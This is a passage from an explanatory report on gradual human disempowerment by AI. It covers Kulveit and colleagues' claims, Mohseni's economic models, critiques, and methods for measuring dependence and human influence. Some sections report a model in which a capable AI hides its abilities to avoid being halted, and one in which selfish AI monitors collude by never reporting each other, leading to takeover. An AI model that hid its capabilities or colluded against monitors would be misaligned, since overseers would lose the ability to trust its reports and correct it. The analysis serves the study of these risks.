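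However, most of the people who insist on this care do work that institutions need. Parents, carers and voters with jobs can press for it, and employers and governments have reasons to keep them content. If AI replaced nearly everyone's work, a whole population would be in the pensioners' position, with no working generation to speak up for it. Compassion and law might still be enough to protect people without that support.

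## Would weakened human influence become permanent?

Suppose the citizens of a country can usually get an unpopular law repealed within a year. As AI takes over more of the work of government, repeal comes to take five years, so their influence has fallen. If later no vote, strike or court case gets any law repealed, their influence has fallen below a critical level. If nothing they or their descendants could realistically do would restore it, the loss is permanent.

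The last three of Kulveit and colleagues' six claims concern harmful incentives, failures that spread between systems, and lasting disempowerment. Permanence needs separate evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki insist, because two countries could lose equal amounts of influence even if only one had a way to regain it. Even fifty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible.

### Harmful incentives

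Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people. Websites, for example, earn money by holding attention, so many test different versions of a page on users and keep whichever holds them longest. Kulveit and colleagues say that such methods have made online content more addictive, and they expect AI systems to find and exploit human weaknesses much faster. They also cite Leggett (2021), who argues that corporations pursue profit more single-mindedly than individual capitalists and that, where regulation is weak, the law can even oblige them to harm people for their shareholders' benefit. A corporation's human staff can still object, leak documents or delay work, but that check would disappear if AI systems that simply carried out instructions replaced them.

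These are examples, and nobody has tested the general claim. AI could also help people prevent harm. A regulator could use it to detect fraud, and a customer could use it to filter out addictive content. The outcome depends on whether AI helps those who profit from harm more than it helps those who try to prevent it. There is some reason to fear that it will, because a company with a large profit at stake will usually spend more to protect it than customers who each lose a little will spend to resist. But this is an old problem that laws and consumer groups have sometimes overcome.

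### How one failure could cause another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which the economy, culture and the state might keep one another in check can also do damage. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its profits to influence both governments and public attitudes.

Their most important example is redistribution. Suppose AI does nearly all paid work, and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every adult 2,000 a month. This protects people's incomes, but the government's money now comes from the companies. When a citizen emigrates, the government saves 2,000 a month and loses no income tax. In Emerson's terms, citizens depend more on the state than they did when they had wages, and the state depends less on them. If they protest, the government can threaten to cut their payments, and they have no taxes to withhold in return. The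 companies do have taxes to withhold, so they can press for lower rates, which would leave less money for the payments.

Other remedies could shift the problem in the same way. If the state regulates AI-made news and entertainment to protect culture, it gains more power over what citizens learn about the state. Giving citizens more direct control over the state also gives more control to anyone who can manipulate public opinion.

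Each step in the redistribution example is plausible, but none is inevitable. A government that people can vote out has a reason to keep paying them even if it doesn't need their taxes. In the tobacco example, many governments later taxed cigarettes heavily, banned advertising and saw smoking fall. The correction came through the same connections between science, public opinion and law that the industry had exploited, although it took decades and came too late for millions of smokers.

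Failures can also spread between systems without growing each time. Suppose people lose 10 points of economic influence on some scale, and each point lost in the economy leads to a loss of half a point in politics, and vice versa. They lose 5 points in politics, which takes away another 2.5 in the economy, and so on. Each further loss is smaller than the last, and the total economic loss levels off at about 13 points. If each lost point instead led to a loss of more than one point in the other system, the losses would grow every round until people had little influence left. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect losses in different systems to reinforce each other, but they don't estimate how strongly. Their fifth claim therefore supports some further loss of influence more clearly than a collapse.

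### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment could be hard to notice, because people would stay well off. Kulveit and colleagues note that standard economic figures could look excellent even if most activity consisted of building and running computers for purposes unrelated to people. Government might also seem to improve, with less crime and better services, while voters and even politicians lost their say in important decisions. They compare the effect on culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate art and share it more widely, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states where they live.

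Absolute disempowerment, in which people cannot secure basic needs, could happen even in a very rich economy if AI-run firms outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. Suppose a woman receives 2,000 a month and spends 1,000 on food, rent and heating. The economy then grows tenfold and her payment doubles to 4,000. Her share of the economy has fallen by 80%, but she is better off than before. Later, competition for land and energy raises the cost of her food, rent and heating to 5,000. Her payment no longer covers them, even though films and software may cost her almost nothing.

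Relative disempowerment can therefore lead to absolute disempowerment without anyone cutting people's incomes. To prevent this, people would need enough money to compete for necessities, or laws that keep some land and energy out of the competition. Kulveit and colleagues cite Korinek and Stiglitz (2018), who worry that people might by then be too weak to defend even their property rights.

Almost everyone would call permanent absolute disempowerment a catastrophe, but permanent relative disempowerment is more controversial. Kulveit and colleagues regard it as an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fall. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that this judgement depends partly on which forms of influence matter and whose interests count. For example, a person who never had much say over the economy might not think she had lost much.

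### When AI systems no longer need people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a mathematical model to locate one critical level. Mutualism is the biologist's term for a relationship that benefits both sides. In the model, people and AI systems are two parties that divide one unit of resources. The AI systems have goals of their own and, to begin with, place no value on human welfare. The main result uses four quantities:

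- x is the share of resources that people get, so the AI systems get 1 − x.
- θ is what AI systems can produce without people's help, as a fraction of what they could produce with it. At 0 they are helpless alone, and at 1 they need nobody.
- x̄ is the smallest share that keeps people and their institutions able to help.
- x_h is the share that makes people as well off as they were before AI.

Some division of the resources leaves each side better off than it would be without the other if and only if

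θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

where "max" means the larger of the two numbers. The reasoning is short. With all the resources and no human help, the AI systems produce a fraction θ of their maximum. If they give people a share x in return for help, they produce 1 − x. This is worth doing only if 1 − x is greater than θ, so they will give up less than 1 − θ. Both sides can gain only if a share below that limit is enough to keep people able to help and to make them better off than before.

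In Mohseni's worked example, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of the resources to be as well off as before. Keeping people able to help takes only 5%. Both sides can therefore gain as long as θ is below two-thirds. If θ is 0.5, the AI systems would give up any share below half, so a human share of 40% would benefit everyone. If θ is 0.8, they would give up less than a fifth, which falls short of the third that people need. If AI made resources ten times as productive for people, they would need only 10%, and both sides could gain as long as θ was below 0.9. Once θ is 1, AI systems gain nothing by giving people any share.

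The condition does not depend on how capable the AI systems are. Even very powerful systems would still have a reason to pay people if they could not run without them, and weaker systems would have no such reason if they could run alone.

People might get a bad deal even when both sides could gain from an agreement. If the AI systems have nearly all the bargaining power, people get only enough to keep them helping or what they could secure if negotiations failed, whichever is more. If failed negotiations would leave people with half of their former welfare, they could get about half of it under an agreement too, even while the AI systems depended on them completely.

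The result depends on the assumption that θ will pass the critical level as AI becomes more capable, which Mohseni states openly but does not derive. For θ to pass that level, AI would have to do all the work that people do, and robots would have to run the entire supply chain for computing. If new tasks that only people could do kept appearing, AI's dependence on people might never end.

People could still do well beyond that level if the AI systems valued human welfare enough. Mohseni uses α for the weight that they give it, from 0 to 1. When θ is 1, people can be better off than before only if

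α > κ × x_h / (κ × x_h + b_H)

Here κ is what the AI systems can produce with one unit of resources, and b_H is human welfare before AI, about 0.63 on the model's scale. If people need a third of the resources, α must exceed about 0.35 when κ is 1 and about 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact figures mean little because they change with the units used to measure each side's welfare. The upward trend also depends on what Mohseni calls "insatiable goals", meaning that AI systems would value extra resources more and more as they became more capable. If limited resources could satisfy their goals, the systems would not need near-perfect concern for people. Mohseni accepts that people could keep what they had if the systems could get everything they wanted without taking anything from people.

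### Comparative advantage and the rule of law

Economists have a standard reason to expect people to keep paid work even if AI were better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write 100 reports or prepare 10 tax returns in an hour, while a person can write one report or prepare one return. For each return it prepares, the AI system gives up 10 reports it could have written, while a person gives up only one. As long as AI time is scarce, it makes sense to leave the tax returns to people, who have what economists call a comparative advantage in them.

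Mohseni discusses the economics writer Noah Smith's 2024 version of this argument, which makes an exception for competition over resources. A person needs land, food and energy. If the resources that keep her alive could run an AI system that prepares two returns in the time she takes to prepare one, the system's owner could afford to outbid her for them. Comparative advantage shows that people's work would be worth something (in the model, that θ is below 1), but not that their work would be worth enough to live on or to keep them as well off as before. Horses could still pull carts after tractors and motor vehicles replaced horses and mules on American farms and roads, but most of the animals' population disappeared.

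It must also be hard to replace one group of people with another. If several groups can supply the same help, they undercut each other until none of them gains from the deal. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls something that AI systems need, such as computing. This group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92. Everyone else becomes worse off than before AI at a much lower θ, unless the AI systems value their welfare. This gap results from Mohseni's assumption that the majority has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Still, the calculation shows that humanity as a whole could keep some influence while most people lost theirs.

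Unlike horses, people can own land and go to court. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that shared values matter less than a law that all parties accept, and that people could live on what they own even after their work lost its value. Powerful people and companies obey courts that have no army of their own.

Mohseni argues that someone must be able to impose heavy losses on whoever breaks the law. Let γ be the loss that people could impose on the AI systems if bargaining failed, as a fraction of the most the systems could produce. People can stay above their former level of welfare if both x̄ and x_h are less than 1 − θ + γ. If people need a third of the resources and θ is 0.8, they must be able to threaten a loss of more than about 13% of that maximum. A fixed amount of damage becomes a smaller fraction as AI output grows, so the threat may weaken over time. If AI systems enforce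 the law instead, people's safety depends on what those systems value.

This answer is less decisive than it looks, because the main model treats all AI systems as one party. In reality, many systems or their owners might need laws to protect their property from one another. If taking people's property would make their own less secure, they might respect everyone's. However, colonial powers often enforced property rights among settlers while taking land from the people who already lived there. So the rule of law could protect people nobody needs, but only if the powerful cannot easily exclude them from it.

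### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios describe societies sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He directs this at both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh, and says that their accounts leave out or barely develop several social mechanisms:

- Negative feedback, in which a change provokes responses that slow it down. He says that the feedback in both accounts only makes matters worse.
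- Interpretation. People act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true, just as a false rumour can cause a run on a sound bank.
- Mobilisation for and against AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI.
- Path dependence and lock-in, in which early choices become hard to undo. Britain's choice of a standard railway gauge in 1846 is one example.
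- Differences between political systems. The United States, the European Union and China regulate AI differently, so it may spread at different speeds and with different results.
- Attachment to AI companions and its opposite, "reactance", the urge to resist when people feel that something is taking away their freedom.

Jedlička's main idea is that the expectation of very advanced AI could transform society before such AI exists. He calls this a "social singularity", in contrast to the "technological singularity", a hypothetical threshold in AI development. If enough people believed that AI was about to make them powerless, they might force governments to stop or redirect it, and the prediction would turn out false because people had believed it.

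Kulveit and colleagues already address parts of this. They discuss revolt briefly, arguing that a government with AI-run surveillance and security forces could stop unrest before it became dangerous. They also expect competition to limit the benefit of differences between countries. If some countries restrain AI and fall behind, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least influence. Lock-in and attachment support their argument, because both make AI harder to give up. Jedlička himself imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" whose livelihoods depend on the industry and who defend it against its opponents.

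Other writers have added some negative feedback. Sahoo's simulations include safeguards that slow the decline. In one version of Mohseni's model, people halt AI development if they expect worse terms later. But neither writer explains how beliefs about AI spread or when a movement becomes strong enough to change policy, so this part of Jedlička's criticism still applies.

Much of the dispute is about timing. A mass movement has far more power if it forms while governments still need human police, soldiers and workers than if it forms afterwards. Resistance can also fail. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt. His critique makes a smooth, uniform decline seem less likely, but it does not show that people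 would regain their influence.

### Would well-aligned AI warn people?

AI systems that did what their users wanted could presumably tell people that they were losing influence and help them do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every system followed its instructions.

For example, suppose ten competing firms each have an honest AI adviser. A firm that replaces its staff saves 5 million a year, but its former workers have less to spend, which costs each of the ten firms 1 million a year. A firm therefore gains 4 million by replacing its staff, whatever the others do. If all ten do so, each saves 5 million but loses 10 million. The advisers can explain this, but each must still tell its own firm that it would be better off financially if it replaced its staff.

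The advisers could also negotiate a binding agreement among the ten firms to keep their workers, which would leave each firm 5 million better off than if all ten replaced them. Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with faster competitors. If the main obstacles are ignorance and the difficulty of negotiating, aligned AI could help a great deal.

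AI advice helps less when interests conflict. If replacing staff harmed only the workers, firms would have no reason to sign an agreement limiting it, and their obedient AI advisers would help them avoid any law that forced them to. The workers' own AI advisers could help them organise, but could not restore the bargaining power they had when firms needed them. Mohseni similarly argues that if AI remains a tool, whether the rest of the population does well depends on how much the people who control it care about them.

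People may also fail to reward honest warnings, as the user ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study suggest. A company that relied on ratings might therefore prefer a more soothing adviser. A system could also have its own reason to keep quiet. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable, a capable system that values continuing to run will hide its abilities whenever hiding has little downside and is likely to work. This holds even for an aligned system, which may expect to do more good by continuing to run. Whether real systems would reason this way is unknown, but the possibility is a problem for any plan that relies on AI systems to report when they have become dangerous.

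### Could people reverse course?

Societies have changed course before, often after serious harm. To change course on AI, people would have to recognise the problem while many of them were getting richer. They would then have to accept the losses from using less AI, and other countries might take advantage of their restraint. If they had also lost the skills to do the work themselves, as in the imagined benefits office, an agreement to stop would have to include years of preparation.

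Reversal would still be possible, since a country could rebuild skills over a generation, even if doing so were very expensive. Anyone who argues that weakened human influence would be permanent has to explain why every such attempt would fail. The clearest mechanism comes from Mohseni's model of competition among AI systems. Suppose some systems leave 20% of their resources to people, other "selfish" systems keep everything, and all of them grow in proportion to what they keep. The selfish systems will spread unless they lose at least 20% to penalties. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take half of their resources, the average loss is 25% and those systems die out. But if the monitors are themselves AI systems, and selfish monitors never report anyone, detection gets worse as selfish systems become more common. Once they make up more than 20% of the total, the average penalty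 falls below 20% and they take over.

The problem corrects itself on one side of this tipping point, but on the other side recovery requires outside intervention, such as human monitors who can still detect and punish the selfish systems. The model assumes that AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Developers who choose which systems to copy could prevent this pattern of growth, as long as they kept that power and used it for everyone's benefit.

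People might find it harder to regain influence in a state run by AI systems than under past dictatorships. Dictatorships that seemed secure have often collapsed without warning, but they needed soldiers and officials who could stop obeying. A state run by AI systems might not need them, though it could have other weaknesses, such as rivalry among its owners or technical failures that only people could repair. Nobody knows how long such a state would last.

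The three claims about human influence therefore have very different support. If AI replaced most human work, people would probably lose some influence, because they would have less to withhold. Whether their influence would fall below a critical level depends on how independent AI systems became and who enforced the law. The claim that people could never recover is supported only by models and arguments about what might stop them, with no direct evidence. But waiting for such evidence would be unwise, because people can bargain most effectively while AI systems still depend on their work. Mohseni therefore recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still requires human work, as well as how capable the systems are.

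## Measuring dependence

To find out whether someone depends on an AI system, an investigator has to know how much the goal they use it for matters to them and how hard it would be to reach that goal another way. Most available figures instead measure how much people use AI, how they feel about it, or how much of some product it makes, and any of these measures can be high where dependence is low.

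### Questionnaires

Psychologists usually study dependence on chatbots by asking people how much they agree with a list of statements. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI used two such lists in their four-week trial of chatbot use, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025). Participants answered both on a scale from 1 to 5. The list on emotional dependence included "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available." The list on problematic use included "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success."

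Many of these lists borrow from research on addiction. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (Tran, El-Haj and colleagues, 2026) describes an 11-item scale for ChatGPT that follows psychiatrists' criteria for addiction, such as preoccupation, withdrawal and tolerance (needing more to get the same effect). Another scale, with six items, was adapted from one for social media. Such criteria can identify compulsive use, but reasonable responses to a useful tool also meet them. For example, a farmer who lives far from any bus route always needs her car to be available and gets anxious when it breaks down because she depends on it, not because she is addicted to it.

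Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question the idea of ChatGPT addiction because there is little evidence that heavy users come to harm or stop functioning. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) raises a similar doubt about social media questionnaires, which turn criteria for substance addiction into a single total score. Tran and colleagues point out that a single score also does not show why people use a chatbot. Someone who uses one all day to work faster can get the same score as someone who does so because he is lonely.

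A newer 12-item scale, the LLM-D12, measures these separately. Six statements concern tasks and decisions ("Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions") and six concern companionship ("I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion"). Tran and colleagues tested a Spanish version on 386 people. The answers fell into the two expected groups and were highly consistent within each. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.86 for tasks and 0.85 for companionship. People with higher scores tended to trust their chatbot more and to score higher for internet addiction.

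These results show that the scale measures something consistently. The study did not take chatbots away from anyone, so it did not test whether people with high scores would struggle without one. The survey also included only people who used a chatbot almost daily or felt significantly dependent on one, so it cannot show how common dependence is in the population.

Scales with different names can overlap. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) dropped two statements about problematic use, on anxiety without access and on failed attempts to cut down, because each overlapped with a statement about dependence in the same survey. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, also removed overlapping statements. If such statements stay in, part of any correlation between dependence and problematic use comes from asking the same question twice.

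The other main weakness of questionnaires is that people can depend on something without noticing, and no wording can fix this. The shop owner who only signs her accounts might feel relaxed about the software, and would get a low score until the provider tripled its price.

### Logs and withdrawal tests

A company can use its logs to see how often users return, at what hours and for what purpose, without relying on users' opinions of themselves. In their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues also rated signs of reliance. At the lowest level, AI is one tool among many and the user functions normally without it. At the moderate level, the user has difficulty functioning without AI and is distressed when it is unavailable. But a transcript contains only what the user happened to mention, and a company sees only its own service. Someone who stops appearing in its logs may have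 become less dependent on AI, or may have switched to one of the many other chatbots, of which the survey in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* listed 13.

Outages are more informative about dependence. If users still got their work done during a day without the service, they had another way to do it.

A withdrawal test creates the same situation on purpose. It comes closest to measuring dependence, but an investigator who lacks a score from before AI cannot tell how much of a drop in performance is deskilling. Suppose two caseworkers each decided 80 claims in 100 correctly before their office adopted AI, and each now gets 95 right with it. Without it, one gets 80 right and the other gets 65. The first caseworker's score drops by 15 even though she has lost no skill, because the system had raised it by 15. The second's drops by 30, and only half of that is lost skill.

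The rules of the test also determine what it measures. If the caseworkers may switch to another company's AI, the test measures their dependence on one supplier, but if they may use only the manual, it measures their dependence on AI. A one-hour test mostly captures surprise, while a month gives people time to recover old habits. Testing emotional dependence means measuring people's distress, which limits how long the test can ethically run and who can be tested.

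### Calculating exit cost

For an organisation, the quantity to measure is exit cost. If the imagined benefits office lost its AI system, its backlog by the time it had rebuilt its staff would be

backlog = months to rebuild × (new claims a month − claims the remaining staff decide a month)

If the 15 remaining caseworkers kept their old speed, a 12-month rebuild would leave a backlog of 12 × (10,000 − 1,500) = 102,000 claims. Halving their speed would add only 9,000. The assumption that recruits decide no claims until the year is over matters more. If they instead became productive at a steady rate through the year, the backlog would be half as large, at 51,000.

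The harm from the backlog can then be estimated. If the office clears the 102,000 claims evenly over the following two years, the backlog averages 51,000 across the three years. With 10,000 new claims a month, each of the 360,000 people who claim in that time waits about five extra months on average. Clearing the backlog on this schedule takes 128 recruits, 85 to replace the staff the office lost and 43 to work through the backlog. At an invented 4,000 a month each, their pay comes to about 6.1 million in the training year, and the extra 43 cost another 4.1 million afterwards. The exit cost is therefore about 10 million in pay, three years of disruption and many late rent payments, before counting the permanent wages of the 85. There is no neutral way to convert late rent payments into a sum of money, so a single total would conceal a value judgement.

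Dependence is measured by the least disruptive exit. If a second supplier could take over in two months, the backlog would be only 17,000 claims. The office would then depend on AI much more than on its supplier, and a law that made changing suppliers easier would leave most of the dependence in place.

An exit cost is a forecast, and the people best placed to make it have reasons to bias it. A manager who wants to reassure a regulator will assume that training will be quick, while one who wants money for reserve staff will assume that it will be slow. A practice week without the system would at least provide a measurement of the caseworkers' speed instead of a guess.

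### Override rates and planted errors

Organisations can more easily count how often staff reject the system's drafts, but this override rate doesn't show how many errors staff miss. Staff at the benefits office override 2% of drafts, or 200 a month. The system could be making 200 errors a month, all of which staff catch, or 1,000, of which they catch a fifth.

The office can distinguish these cases by planting errors. It slips 100 drafts with known mistakes into the caseworkers' queue, counts how many they catch, and removes the rest before any claimant is affected. Airports test their staff similarly, using software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage. If the caseworkers catch 95 of the 100, their 200 real corrections imply about 200 / 0.95, or 211, real errors, of which 11 got through. If they catch 20, the estimate is 200 / 0.20, or 1,000. A sample of 100 leaves the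 second estimate uncertain, with a plausible range of about 700 to 1,500, but it is enough to distinguish a careful office from a careless one.

The method works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the system's real errors lay in how it applied the law, planting a missing date of birth would make staff seem better at catching errors than they are. The calculation also assumes that every real correction was right, but caseworkers sometimes change correct drafts. Planted errors also test only attention, which is just part of dependence, since fifteen caseworkers could not decide 10,000 claims by hand however attentive they were.

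### Indicators for a whole society

Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital. Standard national accounts have no such category; a firm's spending on AI appears as a cost to the firm and as wages and profits at the supplier. Labour's share is measured regularly, but it had been falling for decades before current AI.

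Even an accurate figure for AI's share of GDP could mislead about dependence, because GDP values goods and services at their prices. Suppose a benefits office pays 1 million a year for an AI system that replaced 4 million in wages, and competition between suppliers then cuts the price to 100,000. AI's share of the office's spending falls sharply, but the office depends on the system as much as before.

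They propose counting the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, but no one regularly collects this data, and it is hard to see how anyone could. When a board approves an AI system's recommendation after a brief discussion, the minutes record a human decision. The nearest figures cover much smaller decisions. For example, at the company that He and colleagues studied, a growing share of code changes had no human review.

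Good data on the share of culture that people make exist only for marginal cases such as code. GitHub can count the pull requests that AI agents start, but a count of songs or articles would depend on creators disclosing their use of AI or on software that detects it. Kulveit and colleagues sensibly specify *widely consumed* content, since AI-made songs that nobody plays change very little. They also suggest tracking close relationships between people and AI systems, for which the survey questions and conversation studies are a start.

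Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand the law. Anyone can measure it in 2026, because the texts are public and a computer can count their words and cross-references. But it is a weak proxy, because tax codes baffled people long before AI, and a chatbot may now help people with a statute they could never have read alone. A law could also be short and clear even if voters had no part in making it.

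All four indicators track how much AI does. Measuring human influence also requires checking whether people can still change the result, for instance how often an election or a court ruling alters what a government does. Kulveit and colleagues mention this too, and it may be the most useful item on their list, though it is also among the hardest to quantify.

### Measuring influence in bits

Some researchers have tried to define influence mathematically. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced a quantity they called empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) gives their formula, which in simplified notation is

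empowerment = max I(A; O)

Here A is a series of actions, O is what the person observes afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, which is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about O. "Max" means the highest value over every possible way of choosing the actions, so the result describes what a person could do, whatever she actually does.

A woman has four buttons, each of which reliably opens a different door. If she presses one at random, her choice determines which of four equally likely things happens, so her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If all four buttons open the same door, her choice changes nothing and her empowerment is 0. Eight buttons that open four doors between them still give her 2 bits. Two buttons that open different doors give her 1 bit, but this falls to about 0.53 if each button opens the wrong door one time in ten. Likewise, if a system pays a claim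 whether a caseworker clicks "confirm" or "reject", her click carries no information about the outcome, however much formal authority she has.

Empowerment counts influence over anything, including things nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, show this with a person who has three turns and might want any of four goals. One interface gives her seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. Each turn she can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. A second interface freezes the switches but takes her to whichever goal she chooses. It allows only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because she can reach one of four goals on one of three turns or never reach any. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would therefore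 give her the first interface, even though its switches are useless to her.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, start from goals instead. For every goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would reach it if she tried, and then calculate

power = log₂ (sum over all goals of probability^ζ)

The exponent ζ is set above 1 so that reliable options count for more. If a person can reach any of four goals for certain, her power is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If she would reach each goal only half the time and ζ is 2, the sum is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

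Calculating this figure both with and without the AI system would show dependence. Suppose the shop owner could reach four goals before she had the system. With it she can reach eight, but if she lost it she could reach only two. Her power has risen from 2 bits to 3, while her power without the system has fallen from 2 bits to 1.

To combine scores for many people, Heitzig and Potham give extra weight to those with few options. A simple version adds up 1 divided by the number of goals each person can reach with certainty, and a lower total is better. Two people with four goals each give 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. If one has seven and the other has one, the total is about 1.14, which is worse even though the number of goals is still eight. Heitzig and Potham then add up such scores over time, so that an AI system has less reason to increase people's power today at the expense of their power later. They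 give the distant future less weight in this sum.

These calculations need a model of the world, a model of how people behave and a list of the goals they might have. Researchers can supply all three for a small simulation, but nobody has them for a country. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) uses the same kind of measure and leaves out people's ability to affect what others can achieve, which is a large part of politics. Oberman points to the deeper difficulty that ranking people by their options takes a judgement about which options matter. For example, a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel each have options the other lacks.

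Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer one statistic that a company could calculate from its logs. It compares how often users get the result they wanted with how often they would get it by chance, and gives a minimum for how much an observer could learn about a user's aim from the result. With four possible goals and exactly one delivered each time, a success rate of 90% gives at least 1.37 bits, and a rate of 25%, the chance level, gives 0. But a success rate of 0% gives 0.42 bits, because an observer who knows the system always delivers the wrong goal can rule out the one it delivered. The figure can therefore mislead unless it is reported with the success rate. To calculate it, the company must also know what each user was trying to do.

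### Testing the assistant

Researchers can also test the AI system instead of the person. *HumanAgencyBench* tests whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, avoids pushing its own values, corrects misinformation, leaves important decisions to the user, encourages learning and keeps social boundaries. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) believe these six behaviours support people's ability to shape their own future. They wrote instructions from which an AI model generated 3,000 user requests, 500 for each behaviour.

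Another AI model scores each reply by deducting points from ten. In one test, a student asks for help working out why a statistical measure keeps falling, but doesn't want to be told the answer. A reply loses seven points for giving the full answer and four for asking no guiding questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested a small experiment and scored ten, while the older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero.

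Across 25 models, average scores ranged from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for not pushing values. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Scores also changed sharply between versions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% for keeping social boundaries, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, so a company's models can evidently lose this behaviour within a generation.

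Sturgeon and colleagues also had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The AI evaluator agreed moderately with the average human rating (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement), while individual people agreed much less with the average of the others (0.32). This is reassuring about the evaluator, but it also shows how little people agree on what supports someone's agency. For example, an expert in a hurry may find clarifying questions a nuisance.

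The tests cover single replies to invented users, but dependence builds up over months. A patient, honest assistant could get full marks, and its users could still become unable to manage without it.

### What a court or regulator would need

Researchers can use a rough measure of dependence as long as they admit that it is rough. A regulator who fines a company needs a measure that can withstand a legal challenge, so it must have a baseline, a threshold, a way for outsiders to observe it and some resistance to gaming.

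The obvious baseline for measuring dependence is what people could do before AI, but it isn't always available. An office that has used AI since its first day has no earlier work to compare, and a before-and-after test would find no loss in a child who never learned to write an essay alone. In these cases the law would have to set another standard, such as what a comparable office or pupil can do without AI.

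A threshold is easiest to justify when it follows from a specific harm. If a third of claimants have no other income, the benefits office should be able to decide about 3,300 claims a month by hand, which 40 caseworkers could do but 15 could not. Kulveit and colleagues list the critical thresholds for society as a whole among the open research questions. Cut-offs on questionnaires are limited by measurement error. On a questionnaire with a consistency of 0.85, a person with an exactly average score could belong anywhere from about the 22nd to the 78th percentile. That error is tolerable when comparing groups of thousands, but not when a judge has to decide whether one claimant is dependent.

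Who holds the evidence determines how easily dependence can be observed. An inspector can demand records of when users overrode an AI system, and can plant errors to see whether they catch them. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to observe because the records that would best reveal it are private conversations, which people least want an official to read. In a lawsuit, the alternative is to ask the user, who may gain from exaggerating.

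People start to game a measure once it has consequences. If the law required caseworkers to override at least 5% of drafts, they could meet the target with trivial edits, such as changing a comma. Companies could train their models on tests like those in HumanAgencyBench, which is one reason Sturgeon and colleagues warn developers not to treat the scores as targets. An unannounced withdrawal test is much harder to game. If an outside inspector picks the district and the week, the office can do well only if its staff can work without the system. In an office with ten districts of equal size, the test would affect about 230 claims, a modest disruption for what it would show.

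A government could test its hospitals, banks and benefits offices this way one at a time, but it could not test the whole country at once. Each institution might pass its own test by borrowing staff or changing supplier, which they could not all do at the same time.

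## Laws against holding a person in a condition

Criminal law already forbids some ways of keeping a person in subjection. These offences apply to whoever puts or keeps someone else in that state. In the United States, at least, a state government may not punish a person merely for being in a particular condition.

### Punishing people for what they are

California once made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics". Los Angeles police examined a man named Robinson and saw what looked like needle marks on his arms, which he blamed on an allergy. He was neither under the influence of drugs nor in withdrawal at the time. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him either for using narcotics or for being an addict, and that being an addict was "a status or condition and not an act". The jury found him guilty without specifying the ground.

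In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a conviction for being addicted to narcotics. It reasoned that addiction is an illness, which people can contract innocently, for example from prescribed medicine. The Court held that imprisoning someone for an illness is cruel and unusual punishment, just as one day in prison would be for having a common cold. States could still punish people for buying, selling or possessing narcotics, and could order addicts to undergo treatment, even in confinement.

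Leroy Powell, an alcoholic convicted in Texas of being drunk in public, argued that he could not help it. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his appeal in *Powell v. Texas* (1968). Four of the five justices who ruled against him held that *Robinson* requires only that the accused has committed some act that society has an interest in preventing, even if the act was in some sense involuntary.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024) applied this reasoning to an Oregon city's ban on camping on public land. Homeless people argued that they had nowhere else to sleep. The majority replied that the ban punished an act, not the status of being homeless, because it applied equally to a backpacker on holiday. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court upholds ordinances regulating public homeless encampments* notes that the ruling did not overturn *Robinson* (1962). The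 Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court Allows Cities to Punish Homelessness* objects that the majority ignored another reading of *Robinson*, as a rule against punishing people out of proportion to their blame. On that reading, even a small fine could be too much for someone who had no choice.

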